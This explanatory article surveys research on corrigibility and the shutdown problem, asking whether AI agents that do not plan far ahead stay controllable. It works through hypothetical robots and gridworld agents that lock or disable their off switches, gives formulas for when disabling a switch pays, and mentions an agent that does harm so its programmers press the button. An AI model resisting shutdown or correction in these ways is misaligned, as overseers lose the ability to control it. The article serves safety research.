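# Non-planning agents and corrigibility: whether AI systems that do not plan far ahead stay controllable

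## Corrigibility and the argument that planning undermines it

An AI system is corrigible if it tolerates or assists its developers' attempts to correct it, modify it or shut it down. Ordinary software is weakly corrigible without being designed to be. A spreadsheet program, for example, does nothing to prevent a user from closing it. Corrigibility became a research topic because of an argument that sufficiently capable AI systems will lack it by default. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, so a system that pursues a goal appears to have a reason to prevent its developers from shutting it down.

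That reason to resist shutdown can only affect a system that looks ahead in some way. Planning means choosing an action by predicting and comparing the outcomes of the possible actions, and a system that never does this never concludes that shutdown would be a worse outcome for it. Some researchers have therefore hoped that AI systems that plan only a short way ahead, or not at all, would remain controllable even as they became very capable. Others think these researchers are wrong about where the danger comes from.

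### What counts as corrigible

The technical discussion starts with *Corrigibility*, a 2015 workshop paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong. In the paper, a corrigible agent must meet at least four requirements. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tell the programmers about the failure. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, so any agent it builds must also be corrigible.

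These demands require quite different things of a system. A system that does nothing when someone reaches for the switch tolerates shutdown, and this minimum is called non-resistance. To report a broken button, a system has to detect the fault and act on it. This is active assistance, and it is much less obvious that a system could provide it merely by failing to plan.

Soares and colleagues then narrow the subject to what they call the shutdown problem. For an agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score over outcomes, they look for a function with five properties. It must give the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, no incentive to prevent the pressing, and no incentive to cause it. It must favour building successor agents only if those also obey shutdown commands. In every other respect, the agent should pursue its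 normal goal. Without this last requirement the problem would be trivial, because a machine that does nothing useful is easy to make safe. None of the functions they examine has all five properties.

Paul Christiano (2017), in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, uses the word much more broadly. He wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI and correct his mistakes, keep him informed about their behaviour, clarify his preferences, leave him in effective control of resources, and ensure that his AI systems continue to do all this. Respecting an off switch is a small part of what he wants. He proposes to achieve this broader corrigibility with an "act-based agent", which acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. Those include the preference that the agent be correctable, so it turns off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer wants it to.

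Christiano also claims that corrigibility is a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that a roughly corrigible agent will help make itself and its successors more corrigible. He argues that even an agent with only a rough model of its overseer's preferences can predict that the overseer would like that model to improve. He grants that an agent that has to learn this behaviour may not show it reliably in unfamiliar conditions. If the basin exists, it is an advantage that plain non-resistance lacks. A system that merely doesn't resist correction does nothing to make itself more corrigible, so if its behaviour drifts, a human has to notice.

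### A robot and its off switch

Suppose an office sends a robot to fetch coffee. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off. This robot's off switch is on the corridor wall, under a cover that the robot can lock.

The robot's policy is the rule that maps what it observes at each step to what it does. A policy may be a fixed list of reflexes (door open, go forward; cup full, turn round) or the product of long calculation. The designers score the robot's behaviour with a number called the reward, such as 10 points for delivering the coffee. The robot's horizon is how far ahead an outcome can be and still affect its choices. Designers often also make later rewards count for less by multiplying each reward by a discount factor, a number from 0 to 1, once for each step of delay. If delivery is twenty steps away, a discount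 factor of 0.99 leaves the 10 points worth about 8.2 now, and a factor of 0.9 leaves them worth about 1.2. With a factor of 0, only the reward of the present step counts. A myopic agent is one whose choices depend only on outcomes within the current step or a short episode.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody presses the switch before the coffee arrives. Locking the cover prevents this but delays the coffee, which lowers its score from 10 points to 9. Assume no discounting, and a score of 0 if the robot is shut down. Leaving the cover alone then has an expected score of 0.5 × 10 = 5 points, and locking it has an expected score of 9. A robot that calculates both and chooses the action with the higher expected score will lock the cover, even though nobody gave it a goal about switches.

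Soares and colleagues prove the general version. Locking pays whenever

δ × (v − c) > p × χ

where δ is the amount by which locking raises the chance of staying on, v is the value of the task once the robot has locked the cover, c is the value the agent assigns to shutting down when someone presses the button, p is the chance that it would have stayed on anyway, and χ is the cost of locking. For the robot the left side is 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 and the right side is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

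The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to raise c by rewarding the robot for shutting down. In the example, a reward of more than 8 points removes the incentive to lock the cover. But if the reward exceeds 10 points and the robot can make sure that people press the switch, perhaps by pouring coffee over the carpet, then doing so becomes its best option. Soares and colleagues prove this too, and they point out that such an agent might deliberately do harm to alarm its programmers into pressing the button. Attempts to set the reward so that the agent is indifferent to whether it is shut down have become a research programme called utility indifference.

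### From instrumental convergence to four premises

A robot that sorts mail or proves theorems would also benefit from locking the cover, since very little in this calculation depends on coffee. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different goals make the same intermediate aims useful, such as staying switched on. Steve Omohundro proposed a version of it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its usual form in 2012. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) breaks the resulting argument into three steps. First, for a wide range of goals and situations, preserving itself would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal. Second, agents with those goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation. Third, they are therefore likely to avoid shutdown.

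The inference from usefulness to pursuit is the place where planning comes in, although the wording hides it. That staying on helps with a task is a fact about the world, and it holds of kettles: a kettle that stays on boils more water. Nobody concludes that kettles pursue self-preservation. For the fact to influence what a system does, something in the system has to register it and turn it into action. Spelling this out gives four premises:

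- **P1.** The system plans: it predicts the outcomes of alternative courses of action and compares them.
- **P2.** The model with which it makes those predictions includes its own shutdown.
- **P3.** It values outcomes that lie after the point at which shutdown would occur.
- **P4.** It can find and carry out a way to prevent shutdown.

The list is a reconstruction. No work discussed so far states the argument in exactly this form, but all the parts are in the literature. Soares and colleagues remark that it is straightforward to make simple agents shut down at the press of a button, and that trouble begins only when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider options such as disabling the shutdown code or talking the programmers out of pressing the button. This remark combines P2 and P4. P1 is explicit in a theorem that the philosopher Elliott Thornley published in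 2024 and that Thorstad restates. One of the theorem's six conditions is that the agent chooses by backward induction, meaning that it predicts what it would go on to choose, or get, after each action now open to it, and values the actions by those predictions. P3, the preference for what comes later, is also in the theorem. Under the six conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects if the button stays unpressed will reliably act to prevent the button from being pressed.

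Thorstad's criticism of the instrumental convergence argument suggests that the four premises do not suffice. An agent may have several goals, and some of them, such as respect for what people prefer, may conflict with staying on. Showing that self-preservation serves one goal does not show that it serves the goals as a whole. Christiano's act-based agent is a design that illustrates the same point, since its overseer has preferences about whether it protects itself. Thorstad's reply to Thornley's theorem is a separate argument, based on the difference between unconditional and conditional preferences. His dog would rather eat what it has picked up on a walk, other things being equal, but drops it when he asks.

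The crudest way to use this opening is to subtract points for bad behaviour. Soares and colleagues argue that an agent penalised for deception keeps the same incentive as before and will look for a way to influence its programmers that the penalty does not cover. Their objection applies to penalties added as an afterthought, but not to an agent that prefers compliance from the start. As a matter of logic, Thorstad seems to be right that the four premises lead to resistance only if nothing else the system values outweighs the benefit of staying on. A planner that accepts correction is therefore possible in principle, and the case for doing without planners depends partly on how hard that planner is to build.

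### Four ways to break the argument

The argument needs all four premises, so it does not apply to a system that fails to meet any one of them, as variants of the coffee robot show. A robot that does not plan follows a list of reflexes. It walks past the switch because the list includes a rule to keep walking, and it never compares a locked cover with an unlocked one (no P1). A narrow robot may plan its route skilfully, but on a floor map that shows walls and doors and no switches or power supply (no P2). A short-sighted robot weighs only what happens in the next step, when locking the cover takes effort and has not yet brought any benefit (no P3). Formal results show how the incentive changes as the horizon lengthens. An unintelligent robot may have good reason to lock the cover but be unable to work the latch (no P4).

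The unintelligent robot offers the worst of these trade-offs. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", and the protection disappears as soon as someone makes the robot more capable. They would prefer a system that never runs a harmful search, even one its programmers expect to fail. A reflex agent meets that standard because it runs no searches. But Soares and colleagues were looking for an expected utility maximiser that would have no incentive to resist and would keep doing its job.

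Simple machines usually fail several of the argument's premises at once, and a thermostat fails all four. People have long been able to turn such machines off, but we can learn little from this about which missing property keeps them controllable. That matters a great deal once developers begin to add the missing properties one at a time.

### The claim in its weak and strong forms

The idea of getting safety this way became prominent in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that developers build "tool AI". Such a system would work out options and display them for a person to act on, much as a mapping program displays a route. The dispute resumed in 2021 in an exchange between the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky. In the write-up, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), Ngo expected AI systems to surpass people at programming and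 many types of scientific research while being much less general than one might suppose. Yudkowsky commented that a program that only writes plans becomes an agent once somebody adds a switch that routes its output to a motor.

The claim that non-planning systems stay controllable has a weak form and a strong form, so people who argue about it can easily talk past each other. The weak form is that systems which do not plan, or plan only a short way ahead, do not resist correction. The strong form adds that these systems can also do the work people want from advanced AI, and that they still do not resist correction as their developers improve them.

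The weak claim is plausible, and Soares and colleagues partly concede it in their remark about simple agents. But it does not follow from the argument above, because the four premises describe only one route to resistance and there may be others. Suppose the robot learns its reflexes by trial and error in an office where people often press the switch. On some runs it happens to brush the cover shut, and those runs end in a delivery more often than the rest. Training strengthens whatever preceded the reward, so after enough runs the robot may shut the cover every time without predicting anything. Yudkowsky's broad notion of consequentialism covers cases like this one, because it applies to any process that selects outputs for the outcomes they lead to, whether or not the process visibly plans.

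The strong claim is riskier because its two additions conflict. Developers who want the robot to bring coffee sooner or cope with a blocked corridor have an obvious motive to let it plan further ahead. Each such change may make the robot more useful but also restore a premise whose absence kept it harmless. Even if the strong claim is entirely true, it covers only non-resistance. A robot that runs on reflexes will walk past a broken off switch just as it walks past a working one, unless someone has programmed a reflex for broken switches.

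## Planning told apart from intelligence, narrowness and foresight

The robot that learned by trial and error to brush the cover of its off switch shut looks the same to an observer as the robot that calculated the benefit of locking it. Both deliver the coffee and leave the cover closed. Only the calculating robot plans in the sense of P1, but both create the same problem for the office. Much of the disagreement about non-planning agents arises because people use "planning" for one of these robots, or for both, without making clear which they mean.

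### What planning requires

A system has to predict and compare the outcomes of its options when it chooses in order to plan in the sense of P1. This requires a model, meaning any stored description of how the world responds to actions. The model may be crude, and the predictions may reach only one step ahead. A programmer may have written the procedure, or training may have produced it.

The words "at the moment of choice" matter because many learning systems do something that resembles planning. They store a number for each action in each situation, roughly the average score that followed the action in the past, and take the action with the highest number. Suppose that after months in the office, such a robot has a stored value of 5 for walking past the switch and 9 for locking the cover. The planning robot calculates the same two values. Then an electrician disconnects the switch, and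 somebody enters this fact in both robots' records. The planning robot recalculates and leaves the cover alone, because nobody can stop it now and walking past is worth the full 10 points. The other robot still compares 5 with 9 and locks the cover. When it happens to walk past instead, it receives 10 points. If each such run moves the stored value for walking past a tenth of the way from its current level towards 10, the value takes sixteen runs to rise above 9.

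Machine-learning researchers call the robot with stored values model-free, and the robot that simulates what would happen next model-based. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) points to a similar contrast in psychology between habits, which respond only weakly to the value of their results, and goal-directed behaviour, which selects actions by their outcomes. Psychologists can tell the two apart with a devaluation test. An experimenter teaches a rat to press a lever for food, then makes the food unappealing, perhaps by letting the rat eat its fill. If the rat keeps pressing the lever, it is acting from habit.

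### How resistance gets into each kind of system

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, sorts agents by how they choose actions. A simple reflex agent applies rules to what it currently perceives. A model-based reflex agent also keeps track of what it can't currently see, such as which doors are shut, but it still acts by rule. Goal-based agents work out what would happen if they took different actions, and utility-based agents score those outcomes numerically. Planning starts with the goal-based agents. The term "model-based" can be confusing, because Russell and Norvig's model-based reflex agent has a model but doesn't plan, whereas in machine learning the term means that a system uses its model to simulate outcomes. Learning can improve an agent of any type.

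If a system with fixed responses resists shutdown, that resistance has to come from its designer, who may not have intended it. For example, a robot with the rule "close any open flap you pass" will close the cover of its own off switch.

A system that acts on learned responses learns to resist shutdown from past experience, as the cover-brushing robot did. Whether training teaches it to avoid shutdown depends on how interrupted runs are treated. A system that simulates outcomes can resist without that experience. If it has an accurate floor plan showing a switch it has never encountered, it may lock the switch's cover on its first morning.

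The remaining case is systems that write plans for others to carry out, which people often mistake for systems that don't plan. Such a system might print a route for a human courier. In their 2021 exchange, Ngo suggested that such a system could be safer than one that pursues goals directly, and Yudkowsky asked what criterion it would use to choose which plans to show people. If it chooses plans by their predicted results, it is planning, no matter who carries them out.

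Planning is also distinct from foresight. A planner may look only one step ahead, like a beginner at chess who takes every piece on offer. And behaviour can serve a distant future without any planning. A young squirrel buries nuts in its first autumn, before it has known a winter, because squirrels that buried nuts left more offspring. Similarly, a model-free robot can have stored values that reflect rewards many steps away. So a system's behaviour isn't necessarily short-sighted just because the system doesn't plan.

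### Selection, control and the cat

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* divides optimisation into two kinds. A selection process generates candidates and evaluates each one, and only its final output matters. An example is an algorithm that tries out settings for a neural network and keeps the best. A control process gets one attempt at acting in the world, and each step changes what it can do next. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to steer along a single path and can't try several paths before choosing one.

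Planning, in these terms, is selection inside a controller. A chess program is a controller because it has to play each game move by move, but it chooses each move by searching through many candidates. Demski calls this the best way we know to build powerful controllers. But many controllers don't plan. A thermostat corrects deviations from a set temperature. A plant, which Demski compares to a very complex thermostat, achieves complicated goals in complicated surroundings, although nothing in it seems to represent a target. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is and steer by a formula (Demski isn't sure how actual missiles work). If it never considers an alternative path, it does not plan, even though it has a model and an objective.

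Selection can also take place before the controller begins its work. Natural selection produced the plant's responses, and a training algorithm produces a network's.

When Ngo asked whether animals search for high-scoring results, Yudkowsky answered that a cat plainly finds movements that catch a mouse under varying conditions. But he granted that the part of the cat that does the searching might be hard to find. When a cat misses a mouse, small changes occur all over its brain, and the next time it uses the changed responses. These responses all tend towards a caught mouse because past successes and failures shaped them. If a miss leaves some part of the brain unchanged, as may be true of the visual cortex, that part doesn't belong to this loop of trying and adjusting.

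Consequentialism in Yudkowsky's sense covers both the cat's acquired skill and the chess program's search. He treated planning as one way for a search to succeed, and he thought the danger came from the strength of the search. He imagined a mindless time machine that emits whatever output will in fact lead to the most paperclips. Some outputs that stop people from switching it off lead to more paperclips, so the machine would emit them. A kettle, by contrast, is harmless because nothing selects its behaviour for how much water it boils.

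### Which definition the safety claim needs

If "plan" is read narrowly, in the sense of P1, developers could build many useful systems that don't plan. But the claim that such systems don't resist shutdown is false as a general rule, because the cover-brushing robot resists shutdown without planning in this sense. Cats are a familiar counterexample. A cat that has been to the vet may hide when the carrier comes out, while a kitten that has never seen one may climb in.

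If "planning" is replaced with Yudkowsky's consequentialism, the claim that non-planning systems stay controllable becomes nearly true by definition, because a process whose outputs were not selected for their results could prevent its shutdown only by accident. The claim is then almost useless, since it excludes every system that developers train by rewarding the results of its actions. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a theoretical paper that treats human override as a disadvantage to a system whatever its goal, sets a similarly broad condition. The system's behaviour must be close to what maximising some objective would produce, whether a designer specified that objective, training instilled it or it emerged. The paper's arithmetic rests on four further assumptions, so even in this paper, meeting the condition isn't enough to show that a system would resist override.

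Demski's position lies between the two. *Selection vs Control* allows that a system could optimise powerfully for the wrong thing without any internal search, and severe misalignment could result. Demski would not expect such a system to carry out an explicitly planned treacherous turn, in which it behaves well only until it is strong enough to misbehave. He adds that we don't understand these systems well enough to be confident of this.

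A system that doesn't plan will not work out, when it first meets a new switch, that it should protect itself. I think this is about as much as we can get from the narrow definition, and it is useful. The system's response to the switch comes from its rules or its training, although a habit of closing flaps in one building will carry over to covers in the next. Developers who rely on the absence of planning therefore have to establish both that the system does not simulate its own shutdown when it chooses what to do, and that nothing in its training rewarded behaviour that happened to prevent a shutdown.

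### Five hard cases

The table applies the four premises to systems that differ widely in ability.

| System | Plans (P1) | Its model includes its shutdown (P2) | Values later outcomes (P3) | Can prevent shutdown (P4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No |
| Strong chess engine | Yes | No | Only within the game | No |
| Tiny gridworld planner | Yes | Yes, after learning | Yes | Yes |
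| Language model answering one question | Possibly, within the answer | It has the knowledge but may not use it | Unclear | Only through its reader |
| The same model in a loop with memory | Yes, on many tasks | Often | Yes, if its task continues | Depends on its tools |

The thermostat brings a room to 20 degrees from many starting temperatures, and Yudkowsky noticed the same kind of pattern in the cat. Someone who judges by behaviour could fairly call the thermostat directed at a temperature. But nothing it does affects whether somebody unplugs it, so we can't infer from a system's being directed at one result whether it is also directed at another, such as staying switched on.

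A strong chess engine plans better than any human player, but its model contains only the board and the rules for moving pieces, so it plans only over future moves in the game. If a user closes the program one move before checkmate, the engine does not resist. A commenter on Demski's essay makes the general point that a search always runs inside some model of the world, and if that model doesn't match the world, the search may optimise nothing outside the model. The engine is safe because its model leaves out everything outside the game. More computing power would make it search deeper within the same model, whereas connecting it to a general model of the world would change what it can plan about.

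The gridworld planner is at the opposite end. A gridworld is a simulated grid of squares on which a program moves one square at a time. Suppose this one has ten squares and a goal worth 10 points, and each step subtracts 1 point. The direct route takes four steps and crosses a square where, half the time, an operator halts the program after its second step. A button off this route disables the operator's switch, and going by way of the button takes six steps. The program starts with no information about any of this. It moves at random and records what follows each move in a small table, which includes the interruptions. It then uses the table to plan. The direct route is worth 0.5 × (10 − 4) + 0.5 × (−2) = 2 points on average, and the route by the button is worth 10 − 6 = 4, so the program goes to the button.

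This program meets all four premises, even though it can't speak or recognise a face and its world has only ten squares and one switch. So a very simple planner can resist shutdown while a superhuman narrow one does not, and neither result depends on general intelligence.

Low intelligence does protect people when it makes P4 fail. If the button is behind a locked door, a program that can't open doors will take the direct route. But its scoring and its method of choosing are unchanged. If it gains the ability to handle keys, it will fetch the key, open the door and press the button, provided that the longer trip still scores more than 2 points.

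A language model that answers one question is harder to classify. Researchers have found signs that such networks choose some later words before writing the earlier ones, so P1 may hold over the length of an answer. P2 concerns the model of the world that a system uses to make its choices. The network has surely absorbed a lot of text about computers and off switches, but it could contain the sentence "operators may shut this system down" and never use it in choosing a word. P3 is no easier to settle, because training may or may not have made the network's choices depend on what happens after the answer ends. The network could influence its shutdown only through the person who reads the answer.

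A program can feed the model's output back to it, keep notes between steps, and give it access to files and commands. This leaves the network unchanged, but the whole system can now write down three options, estimate what each would lead to, and act on the best one. It can also read a file that describes when its process will stop, and its task may run past that point. Loops and memory can make planning possible even if a single pass through the network contains none, so certifying that the network alone does not plan is not enough to certify the whole system.

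### Checking from outside and from inside

A claim that a system does not plan can be about its internal algorithm or its behaviour. The definition of planning at the start of this section is about the algorithm. The work on trained networks that Demski was responding to likewise classed a system as an optimiser by its internal structure alone. Researchers can read a chess engine's code to see whether it plans, but they cannot simply read a trained network in the same way, so they watch its behaviour, try to decode its internal states, or do both.

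The simplest behavioural check is to change a fact, make the change known, and see whether the behaviour changes at once, as the electrician did by accident. Yudkowsky offered Ngo a related check for shallow, memorised skill, which was to try an example slightly outside the training data and see whether the system fails. But he added that he would have liked to predict that a language model could learn 27 × 18 without learning the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18, and that Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, had shown how close those two skills were. A system with enough learned responses may therefore pass many tests meant to detect planning.

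MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn behaviour into a number. They ask how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice, the assumed pursuer takes action d with probability

exp(β × U(d)) / Σ exp(β × U(d′))

where U(d) is the expected value of action d for the goal, the sum runs over all available actions d′, and β expresses how reliably the pursuer takes the better action. The measure uses the β that predicts best. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction earns an average log-probability of −0.50 and a coin toss earns −0.69, which gives the mouse a score of 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

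The measure can fail to detect a system's goals about its own off switch. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal that it cannot affect. The gridworld planner with the locked door would therefore score zero for the state of its switch and look harmless until somebody gave it the key. In a small simulated world with a cliff, they also found that the score of an optimal policy fell as they enlarged the goal area from one square to four. Success at an easy goal is weak evidence that a system is pursuing it. Staying switched on is very easy in an office where hardly anyone touches the switch, so months of uneventful service reveal little about whether a system has that goal. Any system whose behaviour is fully predictable also gets a perfect score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, which makes the measure uninformative about a language model's own text.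 MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a low score means a lack of evidence for goals, which need not mean a lack of goals.

Everitt and colleagues try to remove the influence of ability. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (best result the system's abilities allow − random result)

so a clumsy system that does its utmost scores 1. If random choice yields a tower 15 cm high, full use of the system's skills would yield 18 cm, and it builds 16.5 cm, the score is 0.5. They gave eight language models stacking tasks with blocks whose heights the models could measure only imprecisely, and they estimated each model's abilities from separate subtasks. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measuring was part of a larger job. Most did not use their full abilities, and a prompt that urged them on helped only somewhat. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the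 experimenters left out models that reason at length before they answer, so the result can't stand for current systems. The distinction it rests on will last. A weak system can be fully goal-directed, and that is why weakness is such poor evidence of safety.

When an agent takes a wrong turn, its behaviour alone can't show whether it is indifferent to the goal or mistaken about where the goal is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, and trained small networks called probes to decode its internal activity. One probe recovered a rough map that put the agent and the goal near their true positions. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if that map had been accurate.

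Arghal and colleagues also used a probe to look for plans in activity recorded just before the model began to reason. The probe recovered the next five moves in full 7.3% of the time, against about 0.1% for random guessing. It recovered the next move alone 41.5% of the time, and 66.5% once the model had reasoned. So the network seems to carry some information about its route several moves ahead, though most of it is vague. When the researchers altered the activity to move the agent or the goal, the model's actions changed only if they altered all layers at once, not just one. A probe can find information that a system never uses, and the researchers leave the causal link as an open problem. If Yudkowsky is right that one could inspect a consequentialist neuron by neuron and miss what the whole does, failing to find planning would prove little as well.

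Some of the grids contained a locked door, though none contained an off switch. When the door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 trials, which the gridworld planner could not do. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of trials, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned this association in training, since keys in games usually mean progress. If so, one network combines outcome-directed behaviour with something like habit, and it would be misleading to label the whole system a "planner" or a "non-planner".

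*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from mechanism. *The Veto Variable* answers this kind of objection by noting that a measure can state which candidate goal it assumes. I think that is a fair answer for shutdown, where the candidate goal is easy to name. General scales of purpose fit the problem less well. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for such systems, describes a scale by Chiappetta and Mahari that starts with "purely reactive" behaviour, which involves no representation of a goal. Above that are systems that can restate a goal but are easy to redirect. The cover-brushing robot would be at the bottom of this scale even with its cover shut.

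A more direct test would use two grids that are identical except that in one, a detour also disables an off switch. If the model took the detour more often in that grid, the switch would be influencing its choices. To find out whether the model took the detour because it predicted its own shutdown, researchers would still have to alter the internal activity that represents the shutdown and see whether the detours stopped.

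## How the length of the horizon changes the incentive to avoid shutdown

A short horizon is supposed to keep an agent from resisting shutdown by removing P3, the premise that the agent values what comes afterwards. How short the horizon has to be depends on how likely a shutdown is and how much the agent must give up to prevent one.

### A break-even horizon

Suppose an agent earns 1 point at every step while it runs. There is a switch that will end its run before the next step with probability p, and that poses no threat afterwards. The agent can disable the switch now at a cost of c points. Its discount factor is g, and the run has no end date, so its whole future is worth g + g² + g³ + … = g/(1 − g) now. If the agent leaves the switch alone, it loses that sum with probability p. Disabling therefore pays when

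p × g/(1 − g) > c

and the break-even discount factor is g = c/(c + p).

With p = 0.5 and c = 2, the break-even discount factor is 0.8. An agent with a discount factor of 0.7 values its future at about 2.3 points. Disabling the switch would save it half of that on average, or about 1.2 points, which is less than the 2 points it would have to give up. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values its future at 99 points and would give up as many as 49.5 to disable the switch.

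Now suppose the developers improve the first agent, and it finds a way to disable the switch by giving up only 0.1 points. The break-even discount factor falls to about 0.17, so the agent with a discount factor of 0.7 now disables the switch, even though its goals and horizon haven't changed and the operator is no more likely to use the switch. Higher earnings also lower the break-even. An agent that earns 10 points a step and gives up 2 to disable the switch has a break-even of about 0.29.

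| Cost of disabling the switch | Break-even if shutdown has a 50% chance | Break-even if shutdown has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

An agent gains more from disabling a switch that could shut it down at every step than one that could do so only once. If the chance of shutdown is 50% each time and the penalty for disabling the switch is 2, the break-even discount factor is about 0.72. The result is similar if the agent has a sharp cut-off instead of a discount factor. An agent that counts the next n steps in full and ignores everything later disables the one-time switch when p × n exceeds c, where p is the chance of shutdown and c is the penalty. With the same 50% chance, it needs a horizon of more than four steps if the penalty is 2, but only one step if the penalty is 0.1.

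No fixed horizon longer than zero guarantees that an agent is safe. A developer relying on a short horizon has to know the easiest way the agent could disable the switch, and more capable agents tend to find easier ways.

### What a one-step agent does about its switch

With a discount factor of 0, the left side of the inequality is zero, so the agent never gives up any reward to disable the switch. But it also has no incentive to keep the switch working. If the switch's cable lies across the agent's path, and driving over it saves a hundredth of a point in the current step, the agent will drive over it, because breaking the switch doesn't reduce its reward in that step. The switch is therefore safe only as long as nothing else gives the agent a reason to break it.

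The length of a step matters as much as the number of steps. An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 gives an outcome three steps away about half the weight of an immediate one. Three steps might be three seconds for an agent that sends a command to its motors every second, or three days for one that receives an assignment each morning. An agent that cares only about the current step may still plan hours ahead if the step is long enough. If the step is "restock every kitchen in the building by this evening", a shutdown at noon would leave the task unfinished within that step, so the agent has a reason to prevent it.

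Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, treats a step as the interval between one action and the next. Under that definition, he expects agents that ignore everything after the next step to be of little use, because to us they would seem to be "flailing wildly". Developers can make such an agent more useful by lengthening its steps, but it can then do within a step the planning that they prevented it from doing across steps.

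### Thornley's theorems

The break-even example assumes an agent that adds up discounted points. Thornley proves three theorems that assume less. They concern an agent with preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over whole courses of events.

In his basic situation, the agent has three options. It can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. Say the chances of a press are 50%, 10% and 90% respectively. The choice affects these chances and nothing else, so interfering with the button is free. The theorem that the introduction mentioned also works in reverse: an agent that prefers the outcome with a press will reliably try to cause one. The theorem has six conditions:

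- The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- It chooses by backward induction, looking at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, as long as everything else is the same.
- Shifting probability between lotteries that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
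- If it prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.

In the proof, the agent reasons by backward induction, so it treats each option as a gamble between the same two outcomes, "pressed" and "not pressed". If it prefers "not pressed", the last condition makes the 10% gamble the best of the three.

This theorem does not apply to an agent that has no preference between the two outcomes. Thornley's next theorem shows that this is rarely possible for an agent that can compare any two lotteries, a property called completeness. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, it ranks them exactly equal, so anything better than X is also better than Y. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts and, between runs of the same length, prefers the one with more facts. If short and long runs can each yield 0 to 5 facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with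 a long one, and the agent can rank at most 6 of these pairs as exactly equal. In the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 30, it prefers one length to the other and therefore has a preference about whether someone presses the button. Thornley's proposed design gives up completeness for this reason.

The remaining theorem shows that a minimally patient agent will give something up early to influence the shutdown button later. An agent is minimally patient if, in at least one case, it would give up some amount e at an earlier step for a larger gain at a later one, and would refuse an extra e at the earlier step if that meant a larger loss at the later one. Suppose the agent could either continue past the later step or be shut down at that step. If it likes continuing at least as much as being shut down, it will accept e less early on in return for continuing with the larger later gain.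 If it prefers to be shut down, it also prefers shutdown to continuing with e more early on and the larger later loss, so it would give up e to bring the shutdown about. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and unaffected by what other options are available, and that the agent cares only about how well it does at each step and when the shutdown comes.

Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, which Thornley considers a low standard of usefulness. An agent meets this standard if its discount factor is above 50/101, or about 0.495. If it also places no value on an extra step in which it discovers nothing, it will give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step, so that it can discover 101 facts then. More patient agents would give up more facts at the first step to prevent the shutdown.

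The theorem doesn't show that a patient agent will make a sacrifice for survival alone, because the trade also includes a large gain. Nor does it show that the agent will ever be offered such a trade. Thornley recognizes this and calls training impatient agents, by giving them less reward for later successes, a promising approach. He says the key question is whether people can ensure that manipulating the button actually requires a larger sacrifice than the agent would make. The break-even example suggests that this will get harder as agents improve. Thornley adds that, in general, the less patient an agent is, the less useful it can be.

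The first of these theorems doesn't cover agents that violate backward induction, and Thornley doubts that an agent which doesn't think even one step ahead could be useful. But he requires only that we can model an agent as if it had the relevant beliefs and preferences. A robot with well-trained stored values may fit that description in the offices where it learned them, although it computes no predictions. So removing the planning procedure takes the robot outside the theorem only if its behaviour also differs from that of an agent that looks ahead.

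### Power-seeking and the discount factor

Thornley takes the agent's preferences as given. Alexander Turner and colleagues began another line of work, on how many of an agent's possible goals would make it optimal to stay on. Their theorems concern optimal policies in environments where some choices keep more options open than others, and shutdown closes off nearly all options. Their results about where an agent ends up in the long run apply to agents that maximise average reward per step, which corresponds to a discount factor approaching 1.

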